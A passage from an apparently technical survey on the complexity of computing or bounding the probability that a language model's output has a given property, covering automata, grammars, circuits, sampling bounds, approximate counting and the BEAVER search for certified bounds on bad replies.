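where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair random bits. The dollar signs allow only two alignments. If the second block of the pattern lies over the random bits, the pattern matches when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. If the first block does, it matches when x₁ and x₂ are. So the pattern occurs exactly when the condition is true, which has probability 3/8. A longer condition of the same form simply gives a longer pattern, and counting the assignments that satisfy such conditions is #P-hard.

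These hardness results apply when the pattern or automaton is part of the input and can grow. If the automaton is fixed and only the output length grows, one can convert it once into a deterministic automaton of constant size. That constant may be enormous, but the running time is polynomial in the output length. Approximate counting is also possible for nondeterministic automata, even when they are part of the input.

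### Nested structure

Context-free grammars describe the syntax of most programming languages. Unlike finite automata, they can check whether brackets match when the brackets are nested to any depth. A grammar consists of rules for replacing symbols. For example, the rule that S becomes either nothing or "(S)S" generates all correctly matched strings of round brackets. A parse tree records how a grammar's rules produce a string, and a grammar is unambiguous if no string has more than one parse tree.

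For an unambiguous grammar, the probability follows from shorter stretches of text. Suppose a model writes "(" or ")" with equal probability, and let p(n) be the probability that n brackets match correctly. The first bracket must be "(", and its partner splits the remaining brackets into two shorter strings that must each match. With p(0) = 1, this gives p(2) = 1/4, p(4) = 1/8 and

p(6) = 1/4 · (p(0) · p(4) + p(2) · p(2) + p(4) · p(0)) = 5/64.

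Amarilli and colleagues show that the general version takes time proportional to n³ times the size of the grammar when positions are independent. *Marginal Inference queries in Hidden Markov Models under context-free grammar constraints* (Marzouk and de La Higuera, 2022) extends the method to HMMs by also tracking the hidden states at the two ends of each stretch. For outputs of length L, this algorithm takes time proportional to h³L² times the size of the grammar, plus a smaller amount of time to read in the vocabulary.

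Designers of formats such as JSON and SQL often choose grammars that a program can parse from left to right with a stack, a list that changes only at its top. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for HMMs with these grammars. For each symbol that can be on top of the stack, the algorithm computes the probability that the parser removes it after exactly u tokens. To empty a stack, the parser has to remove the top symbol and then everything below it, so the algorithm can combine these probabilities without listing every possible stack. A finite automaton would need a separate state for each stack, which means about a million states for two types of bracket and a nesting depth of 20.

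Ambiguity is a much bigger problem for grammars than for finite automata. Marzouk and de La Higuera prove that the problem is NP-hard for HMMs even if no string has more than two parse trees. Their proof joins two unambiguous grammars, G and H, into a single grammar that accepts whatever either of them accepts. Then

P(G or H) = P(G) + P(H) − P(G and H).

P(G) and P(H) are easy to compute, so a fast algorithm for P(G or H) would also give P(G and H), which reveals whether any string within the length limit satisfies both grammars. Deciding this is NP-hard, because the two grammars can encode the puzzle of arranging given pairs of strings so that the first strings and the second strings spell the same text. P(G and H) would be easy to compute for two finite automata, since their product is also a finite automaton, but the strings that two grammars share may not be generated by any such grammar.

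Amarilli and colleagues strengthen this to #P-hardness for two fixed unambiguous grammars, with independent positions. In their proof, the text records a computation, one line per step. One grammar checks every other step and the other checks the steps in between, so a text satisfies both only if the whole computation is correct.

Their work doesn't settle the question for every grammar. Some grammars with unlimited ambiguity are still easy. For example, if a grammar generates only polynomially many strings of each length, a program can list those strings and add up their probabilities. Amarilli and colleagues also show that, under a complexity assumption, no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is easy.

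### Probabilistic circuits

A calculation can process text in an order other than left to right. For palindromes, Rivaud and Pachet work from the middle outwards, adding the same symbol on both sides at each step. This requires only a table with one entry per symbol, whereas a deterministic automaton reading from left to right has to store the entire first half of the text. For the example chain and a length of 4, the palindromes are aaaa, bbbb, abba and baab, with a total probability of 0.6375. If the required equalities between positions can cross in arbitrary ways, however, the problem becomes #P-complete for Markov chains.

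Probabilistic circuits are a general way to describe such calculations. A circuit starts from the probabilities of single tokens at single positions and combines them using sums and products. When a circuit represents a property and the positions are independent, it gives the right answer if it meets two conditions:

- The factors of each product concern different positions. (The product is then called decomposable.)
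- The terms of each sum cover sets of outputs that don't overlap. (The sum is then called deterministic.)

For two fair bits, the property "at least one bit is 1" shows why the second condition matters. Adding P(x₁ = 1) and P(x₂ = 1) gives 1 because the sum counts the output 11 twice. Splitting the property into "x₁ = 1" and "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1" gives the correct answer, 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Computing the probability takes one pass through a valid circuit, so the main question is whether a small one exists.

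An HMM is a circuit with sums over its hidden states. These sums may overlap because several paths through the hidden states can produce the same output. Combining a model's circuit with a property's circuit efficiently generally requires that both divide up the positions in compatible ways. An HMM and a deterministic automaton meet this requirement because both process the positions from left to right.

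Amarilli and colleagues use circuits for nearly all of their tractable cases. The exception is automata with at most k paths per output, where their algorithm relies on subtracting path counts. They leave open whether circuits can handle this case too. They also allow a step that subtracts a probability from 1, which lets them handle texts that are not repetitions of a shorter text, and texts made of two palindromes in a row.

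### Questions that stay hard for automata

Even for an HMM, finding the single most probable output is NP-hard. The proof encodes a formula with m variables and K ≥ 2 clauses as an HMM. The HMM picks one clause at random, without revealing which, and writes m fair bits as values for the variables. Its hidden state tracks whether the bits so far make the clause true. It then writes 1 if the clause is true, and otherwise one of two filler tokens with equal probability. The HMM needs only about 2Km hidden states.

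An assignment followed by 1 has probability 1/2ᵐ times the fraction of clauses it satisfies. In the running example with two clauses, 101 followed by 1 has probability 1/8, and 100 followed by 1 has probability 1/16. An output with a filler has probability at most half of 1/2ᵐ. So the most probable output has probability 1/2ᵐ if the formula is satisfiable and less if it isn't.

The most probable *path* of an HMM, by contrast, is easy to find with the Viterbi algorithm, which replaces the sums in the forward algorithm with maxima. If each output has only one path, as in an n-gram model, the algorithm also finds the most probable output of a given length.

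Choosing the best prompt is also hard. An automaton can read a prompt, make random moves that depend on each token, and end in an accepting state with some probability. Deciding whether some prompt of at most n tokens raises this probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the forward algorithm can check a proposed prompt, and the construction with randomly chosen clauses proves hardness when the prompt supplies the bits. For general autoregressive models, the corresponding problem is NPᴾᴾ-complete because checking a single prompt is already hard.

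If the prompt can have any length, the question is undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) lists three proofs: one by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda from 1969, a related one by Volker Claus, and an independent one by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton from 1989. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) shows that the question remains undecidable for one fixed automaton when only its starting probabilities vary. The matrix inverse adds up the weights of all outputs, but it does not identify the string with the largest value.

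### Exact answers for any autoregressive model

Some event probabilities are easy to compute for every autoregressive model, including transformers. The probability that an output begins with k given tokens is a product of k next-token probabilities, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. The probability of any property that depends only on the first k tokens is the sum of the probabilities of the beginnings that have it. One forward pass gives the exact probability that the first token is "Yes". With a vocabulary of 50,000, a property of the first two tokens may require up to 50,001 passes, and a property of the first three may require about 2.5 billion.

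It is also easy to compute the probability that a reply is on a short list of complete outputs. To find the probability that a reply consists of one of 3,294 addresses and nothing else, a verifier can score each address separately, at least if each has only a few tokenisations. The calculation becomes hard when arbitrary text may come before the address.

Conditioning on a prefix of *characters* is harder, because the prefix may end in the middle of a token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-2. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", the model gives the token " one", which includes the leading space, a probability of 0.98. If the user types that space at the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, because tokens usually include the space before a word and a separate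 space followed by "one" is very unusual.

The probability of a character prefix is a sum over what Vieira and colleagues call its covering. The covering is the set of token sequences that spell out the whole prefix only once their last token is added, though that token may extend past the end of the prefix. Every output that starts with the prefix begins with exactly one of these sequences, so the sum counts each output once. The covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, but one of them, "Hello" + "," + " world", has about 98 per cent of the total probability.

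The covering is always finite, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the prefix. Vieira and colleagues also give an approximate version that keeps only the most probable groups of sequences at each step, so its running time grows linearly with the length. The result is a lower bound on the exact total, because the omitted terms are never negative.

This exponential growth comes from the transformer, as it does in Geh and colleagues' hardness proof for the total probability of a string. With an n-gram model over tokens, the sum over all tokenisations could be computed in polynomial time, because the property automaton only has to track how many characters of the string the tokens have spelled so far.

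The sum is also easy for a transformer if only standard tokenisations count. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a prefix of n bytes needs at most nℓ runs of the model, where ℓ is the length of the longest token in bytes. Once the last token is fixed, everything before it has only one standard tokenisation. For a prefix of 100 bytes and tokens of up to 20 bytes, that is at most 2,000 runs.

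This answer is exact only if the model never produces a nonstandard tokenisation. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated how much probability is lost by ignoring nonstandard tokenisations in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*. In most cases, including them changed the logarithm of the probability by no more than 0.5 per cent, though the gap was larger for texts with long, complex words. Even 0.5 per cent can matter for a long text. If the natural logarithm of its probability is −300, a 0.5 per cent change is 1.5, which multiplies the probability by about 4.5.

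## Does accepting an approximate answer make the problem easy?

Accepting additive error makes the problem easy for every language model, because a verifier can run the model repeatedly and count how many outputs have the property. The problem remains NP-hard with relative error, because an estimate within a fixed percentage of the truth has to distinguish a tiny probability from zero. The main exceptions are n-gram and hidden Markov models combined with nondeterministic automata or grammars, for which exact answers are #P-hard but good relative estimates take only polynomial time.

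### Additive error

Suppose a verifier draws N independent outputs, and a fraction p̂ of them has the property. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true probability:

Pr(|p̂ − P(E)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2Nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating to within 0.01 then takes 18,445 outputs, and estimating to within 0.001 takes 1.84 million. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of outputs by 100. Increasing the confidence has a much smaller effect. Reducing the chance of a wrong estimate from one in twenty to one in a billion raises 18,445 to about 107,000.

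The number of outputs given by the formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, the vocabulary or the length cap L. These affect only the computation needed for each output, which is at most L forward passes, so 18,445 outputs of 200 tokens take about 3.7 million passes. A verifier can also use the same outputs to estimate the probabilities of many properties. To be 95 per cent confident that the estimates for all 3,294 Enron addresses are within 0.01 of the true probabilities, it can divide δ by 3,294, which raises the number of outputs to about 59,000.

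Sampling works even for the model built from a formula φ, which writes a random assignment and stops early if the assignment satisfies φ. With 300 variables, 18,445 runs estimate the fraction of satisfying assignments to within 0.01. This is consistent with #P-hardness, because recovering the exact count requires an error of about 2⁻³⁰¹, which by the same calculation takes about 3 × 10¹⁸¹ runs. Similarly, Kwisthout finds in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that sampling is efficient for Bayesian networks if the permitted error is at least one over a polynomial in the size of the network, but that the problem is PP-hard if the error has to be exponentially small.

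Deciding whether P(E) is above 1/2 is PP-complete for the same reason. If the verifier knows that P(E) is either below 0.49 or above 0.51, it can determine which with 95 per cent confidence by sampling 18,445 outputs. In the hard cases, P(E) is extremely close to 1/2.

### Additive error without randomness

Sampling always has some chance of giving a wrong estimate. A deterministic algorithm would avoid this, but one that worked for every model in polynomial time would prove that P = BPP, settling a major question in complexity theory. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. For any such algorithm and input, we can build a language model that writes out the algorithm's coin flips followed by its answer. The model ends with "yes" with probability at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes,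 and at most 1/3 if it is no. A deterministic estimate of this probability to within 0.1 would reveal the right answer, so every problem in BPP would also be in P.

Replacing a randomised algorithm with a deterministic one in this way is called derandomisation. Kwisthout describes P = BPP as a conjecture. The obvious method is to run the algorithm on every possible sequence of coin flips. This takes 2ᵏ runs for k flips, so it is efficient only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. Kwisthout shows how to keep the number of flips within this bound for some Bayesian networks, under restrictions that include a fixed maximum number of parents per variable.

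### Relative error

The model built from φ stops early with probability zero if φ has no satisfying assignment, and with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ if it has one. An estimate with a relative error of at most 10 per cent must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, and so must an estimate that may be off by a factor of a million. Any algorithm that guarantees an estimate within some fixed factor, however large, can therefore be used to decide whether φ is satisfiable. Kwisthout traces this result for Bayesian networks to Gregory Cooper's work of 1990.

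Randomised algorithms don't avoid the difficulty. A program could use one to set the variables of φ one at a time, choosing values that keep the estimated probability positive, and then check the finished assignment. It would never declare an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, and it would nearly always find a satisfying assignment if there was one. Problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve with this one-sided error form the class RP. In *Approximate Counting for Symbolic Automata*, Meel, Mathur and de Colnet (2026) note that #SAT is unlikely to have a randomised polynomial-time approximation scheme, since one would exist only if NP = RP.

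The argument still works when softmax gives every output a positive probability. In the two-layer transformer that checks a formula with 300 variables, the probability of an early stop is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁹ if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ if it is satisfiable. An estimate within a factor of a billion would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable.

All of these hard cases involve extremely small probabilities. If P(E) is at least one over a polynomial, sampling also achieves any fixed relative error in polynomial time.

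### Approximate counting with an NP solver

Relative estimates are nevertheless much easier than exact counts. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate any #P function to any fixed relative error if it can call a solver for NP problems, a result that goes back to Larry Stockmeyer's work in 1983. The usual proof uses random parity constraints. Each constraint picks a random set of positions in a bit string and requires the number of 1s there to be even, or requires it to be odd.

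Let S be the set of coin-flip sequences that make a sampler produce an output with the property. The algorithm estimates the size of S as follows.

1. Each random constraint removes about half of S. For example, suppose S consists of the assignments 010, 011, 101 and 111. Requiring an even number of 1s in the last two positions leaves 011 and 111.
2. After i constraints, about |S|/2ⁱ sequences remain. Whether any remain is an NP question, because a program can check a proposed sequence by running the sampler, the test and the constraints.
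3. The algorithm asks this question several times for each i, with new constraints each time, and finds the first i for which there is usually nothing left. This determines |S| to within a factor of 6.
4. For a better estimate, the algorithm applies the same procedure to lists of 181 sequences from S. There are |S|¹⁸¹ such lists. An estimate of that number to within a factor of 6 gives |S| to within the 181st root of 6, which is just under 1.01.

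The theorem places relative approximation at a low level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas Toda's theorem shows that exact counting is at least as hard as every level. So the two problems can be equally hard only if the hierarchy has finitely many distinct levels, which most complexity theorists doubt. If P equaled NP, relative estimates would take polynomial time, but exact counts might not.

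ApproxMC, a program Meel and colleagues mention, uses an ordinary SAT solver to count the satisfying assignments of formulas in this way. For a large language model, the formula would be far too large because it would have to describe entire forward passes, so the theorem doesn't yet give a practical method.

### What rare failures cost

A verifier who samples N outputs and sees no failures can still infer an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p or more, the chance of seeing no failures is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than e⁻ᵖᴺ. That chance is at most 0.05 when N is at least ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. To certify a rate below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, a verifier therefore needs about 3 million outputs with no failures.

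Estimating a rate takes far more. The Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that gives better results for rare events, is

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ εp) ≤ 2 · e^(−ε²pN/3).

For a relative error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this gives N = 1,107/p. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 1.1 billion outputs, of which about 1,100 are failures. The bound is somewhat cautious, since a normal approximation suggests that 380 million would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality with an additive error of 10⁻⁷ would require 1.8 × 10¹⁴ outputs, because it doesn't take into account that the event is rare.

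| Failure rate | Outputs needed to rule it out, if none fails | Outputs needed to estimate it to within 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 11 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.1 billion |

These numbers depend on p, which the verifier doesn't know in advance. The verifier can instead keep sampling outputs until it has seen a fixed number of failures, say 1,000, which takes 1,000/p outputs on average. If p is zero, this procedure never ends.

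When the number of outputs is fixed instead, Clopper–Pearson intervals give a range for p. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply them to harmful replies to a fixed prompt. Suppose x of n outputs fail. For a confidence of 1 − α, the ends of the interval are the two rates at which the observed result would be only just plausible:

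- The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have probability α/2.
- The upper end is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have probability α/2.

For 4 failures in 10,000 outputs, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.00011 to 0.00102, a factor of more than nine. If there are no failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n at 95 per cent confidence. The rule of 3/n gives a slightly tighter bound because it puts the whole 5 per cent risk of error on the upper end.

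The interval contains the true rate with at least the stated confidence for every p and every n. The familiar formula based on the normal distribution doesn't have this guarantee. After a run without failures, it gives an interval of zero width at p = 0, as if failures were impossible.

Nazeri and colleagues show that a Clopper–Pearson interval can reveal little about a rare event. They sampled replies to one prompt at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes the next-token probabilities more even, and a lower one makes them more concentrated. At a temperature of 0.7 there were no harmful replies, so the lower bound on their probability was zero. At 1.0 there were four, and the interval jumped as they appeared. The interval's guarantee requires the number of outputs to be chosen in advance, so a verifier who stops as soon as the interval looks good loses the guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues'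 own method instead searches for harmful replies to get a lower bound that holds with certainty.

Any method of analysing the samples needs on the order of 1/p of them. Consider two models that are identical, except that the first never fails and the second fails with probability p. A verifier sees N outputs from one of them and has to decide which model produced them, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case. Outputs from the first model never include a failure, so the verifier must answer "the first" at least 95 per cent of the time when it sees N outputs without a failure. Such outputs look the same when they come from the second model, which produces them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The verifier's chance of error on the second model is therefore at least 0.95 · (1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most 0.05, N must be at least about 2.94/p, so the simple test with 3/p outputs is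 almost optimal.

Access to the next-token probabilities doesn't help in the worst case. Botta and colleagues' model with a secret bit sequence outputs an even number of 1s with probability 2⁻⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾, and finding such an output takes on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹ forward passes, which is again 1/p. Importance sampling and splitting can do much better on particular models by steering the sampling towards failures.

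### Conditional probabilities

A verifier may want to know how often a reply includes a warning, given that it contains working exploit code. This is a conditional probability,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Unless the condition B is a fixed beginning, the straightforward method is rejection sampling, which discards every output that doesn't satisfy B. An additive error of 0.01 still requires 18,445 outputs, but all of them must satisfy B. If one output in a thousand does, the verifier has to draw about 18.4 million.

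When the condition is rare, even a rough additive estimate of a conditional probability is NP-hard to compute. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks to within any fixed additive error below 1/2. According to Kwisthout, their proof works even when there is only one observed variable and each variable has at most three parents.

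A language model can show the same effect. Suppose φ has m variables, and the model writes m random bits as the assignment, then m + 7 more random bits. It ends the text with a star if the assignment satisfies φ or the extra bits are all 0, and with a dash otherwise. We ask how likely the assignment is to satisfy φ, given that the text ends with a star.

If φ is unsatisfiable, the answer is 0. If it is satisfiable, at least one of the 2ᵐ assignments produces a star, while the further bits are all 0 with probability only 1/2ᵐ⁺⁷. Nearly all stars therefore come from satisfying assignments, and the answer is at least 1/(1 + 1/128), about 0.992. For example, four of the eight assignments satisfy (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the model writes ten further bits, and the conditional probability is 0.999. An estimate with an additive error of 0.49 is therefore enough to decide satisfiability. Without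 the condition, sampling easily answers the same question to within 0.01.

Conditioning on an event adds little difficulty when error is measured relative to the true value, because dividing an estimate of P(A and B) by an estimate of P(B) gives an estimate of P(A | B). If each of the two estimates is within a factor of 1.01 of the true value, the result is within a factor of 1.01², or about 1.02.

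Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, emphasise that the hardness depends on probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and they give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for networks without such small probabilities. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the algorithm requires the highest and lowest probabilities of each value, over all settings of the parents, to differ by at most a polynomial factor. A network that meets this requirement cannot encode a formula, because a formula's clauses are nearly deterministic functions of its variables. Language models are far from meeting it, since the same token may be almost certain in one context and almost impossible in another.

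### Nondeterministic automata

Computing the exact number of strings of length n that a nondeterministic automaton accepts is #P-hard. But checking whether that number is zero is easy, because a program only has to look for a path of length n from the start state to an accepting state, so the argument from satisfiability doesn't apply. For more than two decades, the best known approximation algorithm took slightly more than polynomial time. Then *Efficient Logspace Classes for Enumeration, Counting, and Uniform Generation* (Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues, 2019) gave an FPRAS.

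Two simpler methods fail. The first draws random strings and tests them, which takes too long if accepted strings are rare. The second picks a random accepting path, counts how many accepting paths its string has, and divides the total number of accepting paths by that count. This gives the right answer on average, but a typical estimate can be far off. Suppose one string has 2¹⁰⁰ accepting paths and another 2⁵⁰ strings have one each. A random accepting path almost always belongs to the first string, so the estimate is almost always about 1, although the true number of accepted strings is about 10¹⁵.

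Arenas and colleagues' algorithm works through the string lengths in order, using the estimates for each length to compute those for the next. For each state and length, it keeps an estimate of how many strings of that length can reach the state, and a random sample of those strings. If two states lead to the same next state on the same token, some strings may reach it through both, so adding the two estimates would count those strings twice. The algorithm instead takes the full estimate for the first state and adds only the number of the second state's strings that could not have come through the first. It estimates that number by testing each string in the second state's sample, which is fast.

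Sun and Meel's property that "Alice" and "Bob" occur two positions apart shows how this works. In texts of four words, with three choices for each word, 18 texts have the two names in positions 1 and 3, and 18 have them in positions 2 and 4. Adding these gives the 36 paths. If the algorithm draws 100 texts from the second group and finds that 78 of them don't belong to the first, its estimate is

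18 + 18 · 0.78 = 32.04,

and the correct number is 32.

Sampling estimates the fraction 0.78 only to within an additive error, but that is enough to keep the *relative* error in the total small. Each group is part of the total, so an error of 0.01 in the fraction changes the total by at most 1 per cent. The errors multiply from one length to the next, but if each step is accurate to within 0.01 per cent, the result after 100 steps is accurate to within about 1 per cent. The algorithm builds accepted strings from shorter ones, so it doesn't rely on finding a rare accepted string by chance.

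This first algorithm was far too slow to use. For automata with 100 states, strings of length 100 and an error of 10 per cent, its proven guarantee requires about 2 × 10³⁵ sampled strings for each state and length. *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (2023), by Meel, Chakraborty and Mathur, reduced the running time by requiring weaker guarantees on the intermediate samples. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (2025), by Meel and de Colnet, made a larger improvement. The table gives the running times for s states, length n, relative error ε and failure probability δ. It omits constants, and the first two rows also omit logarithmic factors. The last column uses δ = 0.05.

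| Algorithm | Running time | Steps for s = n = 100 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arenas and colleagues | n¹⁷s¹⁷ε⁻¹⁴ · log(1/δ) | 3 × 10⁸² |
| *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* | (n¹⁰s² + n⁶s³)ε⁻⁴ · log²(1/δ) | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| Meel and de Colnet | n²s³ε⁻² · log(ns) · log(1/δ) | 3 × 10¹³ |

The earlier algorithms drew new samples for every state by building each string backwards from its last token, with a round of estimates for every token. Meel and de Colnet instead extend the samples from the previous length by one token. If a string can reach a state in several ways, they accept it only through the first possible predecessor in a fixed order, so no string has more than one chance of being accepted. Samples for different states are then no longer independent, because they may have been extended from the same shorter string. Most of the proof shows that this dependence does little harm, because only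 a limited number of pairs of strings share a long history. Meel and colleagues report that an implementation called FASTNFA has since shown that such schemes can be effective in practice.

Whether these algorithms succeed depends on which event the verifier asks about. Rivaud and Pachet's automaton accepts exactly the assignments that make some clause of a formula false, and their construction works for clauses of any length. The new algorithms estimate the probability of acceptance to within 1 per cent. The probability of rejection is the fraction of satisfying assignments, which has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. Subtracting the first estimate from 1 doesn't help if nearly every assignment is accepted, because the estimate's error can be far larger than the probability of rejection.

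### Grammars and weighted models

The same approach extends to context-free grammars, including ambiguous ones. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) gave the first FPRAS for the number of strings of length n that a grammar generates. If a rule joins two parts, the algorithm combines every sampled string for the first part with every sampled string for the second and keeps a random selection of the results. If there are several alternative rules, it removes duplicates in the same way as for automata. It also rearranges the rules so that their nesting depth grows only with the logarithm of n. The running time is polynomial but includes a factor of n¹⁵, which is 10³⁰ for strings of 100 tokens. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) adds that summing the estimates for each length gives an FPRAS for the number of strings of up to n tokens, which is the count needed when output length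 is capped.

For two unambiguous grammars G and H, exact counting is hard because P(G and H) could be computed from the exact value of P(G or H). A relative estimate of P(G or H) isn't precise enough for this. If P(G) and P(H) are both 0.3 and P(G and H) is 0.0001, then P(G or H) is 0.5999, and a 1 per cent error in it is about 60 times as large as P(G and H). So P(G or H) can have an FPRAS even though P(G and H) has none unless NP = RP.

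These algorithms count strings, but the probability of an event is a sum of weights. Making numbered copies of each token turns these weights into counts. If every probability is a multiple of 0.01, a token with probability 0.37 becomes 37 copies, and one with probability 0.05 becomes five. There are 100ⁿ strings of n copies, and the fraction of them with the property equals P(E). For an n-gram model, the number of copies of a token depends on the tokens before it, which the automaton can track in its states.

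The same method works for a hidden Markov model if each copy also records the hidden state, so that different hidden paths give different strings. The number of strings for a text is then 100ⁿ times the text's total probability. Each string is counted once, even if its text has several accepting paths in the property automaton, whereas the forward algorithm would wrongly count it once per accepting path. Event probabilities for hidden Markov models and nondeterministic property automata therefore have an FPRAS, although computing them exactly is #P-hard.

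Realistic probabilities have many digits and would need an enormous number of copies. *When is Approximate Counting for Conjunctive Queries Tractable?* (2020) avoids listing the copies by using automata in which a single transition carries a whole set of symbols. The number of strings that pass through a transition is the number that reach its starting state times the size of the set. Meel and colleagues extend the faster method to such automata. Their algorithm needs only to test whether a symbol is in a set, estimate the set's size and draw a nearly uniform sample from it. Its running time grows with the number of transitions and doesn't depend directly on the number of symbols. For grammars, a short block of extra bits after each token can serve as the copy number, which gives an FPRAS for hidden Markov models with grammar constraints too.

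Approximate counting can also be used to generate text that meets a condition. Arenas and colleagues' algorithm starts with a preparatory phase that succeeds with high probability. If it succeeds, the algorithm then draws accepted strings with exactly equal probabilities, and each attempt fails with probability at most one half. When applied to the copies, it draws texts from a hidden Markov model in proportion to their probabilities given the condition, even if the condition is specified by a nondeterministic automaton.

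None of this carries over to transformers in general, because their prefixes can't be grouped into a small number of states.

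## Can searching the tree of outputs give guaranteed bounds?

Searching part of the tree of possible outputs gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability of an event. This works for any autoregressive model, including transformers. In experiments with replies of up to 32 tokens, the bounds were often narrow enough to be useful. With longer or more varied replies, a search can take many forward passes and still leave nearly all of the probability unresolved.

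### Bounds from a partial search

The tree starts from the empty output. Each branch adds one token, so each node is a prefix. A path ends when the output is complete.

Suppose a program has explored part of this tree, and E is the set of bad outputs. The total probability of 1 then consists of three amounts:

- G, the probability of the complete outputs that the program has tested and found to be good
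- B, the probability of the complete outputs that it has tested and found to be bad
- U, the unresolved probability of all other outputs

This gives the sound bounds

B ≤ P(E) ≤ B + U.

The program can compute U without visiting those outputs, because the probability of a prefix equals the total probability of all outputs that begin with it.

Scoring randomly sampled outputs also gives such bounds, but it wastes many forward passes. A repeated output doesn't improve the bounds, and the program runs a forward pass for every token of every output, even if the output begins with the same tokens as an earlier one.

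### How BEAVER searches

BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores the most probable parts of the tree first. The version of November 2026 works as follows.

1. Start with the empty prefix, which is unresolved and has probability 1.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved leaf of the explored tree.
3. If it is an incomplete prefix, run one forward pass and add a new leaf for each possible next token. The new leaves have the same total probability as the old one, so the bounds don't change.
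4. If it is a complete output, test it and move its probability from U to G or B. This takes no forward pass.
5. Stop when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. A reply is bad if it contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of the system's password file. After the first forward pass, the most probable opening is "ls", at 0.60. The two forbidden commands "rm" and "chmod" have 0.12 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.23 is divided between "echo" (0.15), "cat" (0.05) and an empty reply (0.03). With ε = 0.08, the search takes eight forward passes and tests four complete replies:

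| Reply | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | good |
| ls | 0.18 | good |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | good |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | bad |

So G is 0.58, B is 0.09 and U is 0.33, and the probability of a bad reply lies between 0.09 and 0.42. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf but not their total. Four of the unresolved leaves are complete replies that the program could test without another forward pass. Testing them would narrow the range to between 0.12 and 0.34.

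If a bad prefix can only lead to bad outputs, the program can also test prefixes. In the example, it can count "rm" and "chmod" as bad as soon as they appear. This raises B to 0.17 and reduces the number of forward passes to five. A good prefix doesn't guarantee a good output, because the text may still turn bad later. The program can therefore prove that a prompt is risky more easily than it can prove that it is safe.

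Modern vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER doesn't store a leaf for each one. At each step in the experiments below, it kept the most probable tokens until they covered 99 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of 500. It added the probability of everything it discarded to U, so the bounds still held for the full model. In each of the three tasks, this raised U by an average of at most 0.024.

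### In what sense the search is optimal

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER's search order reaches any tolerance ε with the fewest possible forward passes. The theorem covers every program that starts from the empty prefix, explores one prefix per forward pass and tests only complete outputs. Such a program has to explore every incomplete prefix with a probability above ε, or it will leave an unresolved leaf that is too probable. BEAVER explores exactly these prefixes. It never has to go through a less probable prefix to reach a more probable one, because adding a token can't increase a prefix's probability.

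A program that the theorem doesn't cover may need fewer passes. In the toy example, testing prefixes early took five passes, fewer than the theorem's minimum of eight. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that analyse the model's weights, or that group prefixes with the same future, as the forward algorithm does for hidden Markov models.

Moreover, the theorem is about reaching a tolerance, not about getting the narrowest bounds from a given number of passes. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. After "B" the output always ends, and after "A" it continues with many random tokens. BEAVER uses its second pass on "A" and resolves nothing. A program that explored "B" instead would resolve 0.4 of the probability.

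Wadhwa and colleagues tried two other search orders on two of their models. One picks the next leaf at random in proportion to its probability, and the other favours parts of the tree where the search has already found bad outputs. Both orders needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes as the original to finish, and certified almost the same number of prompts as risky and slightly more as safe.

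### The cost is small, but the bounds can be useless

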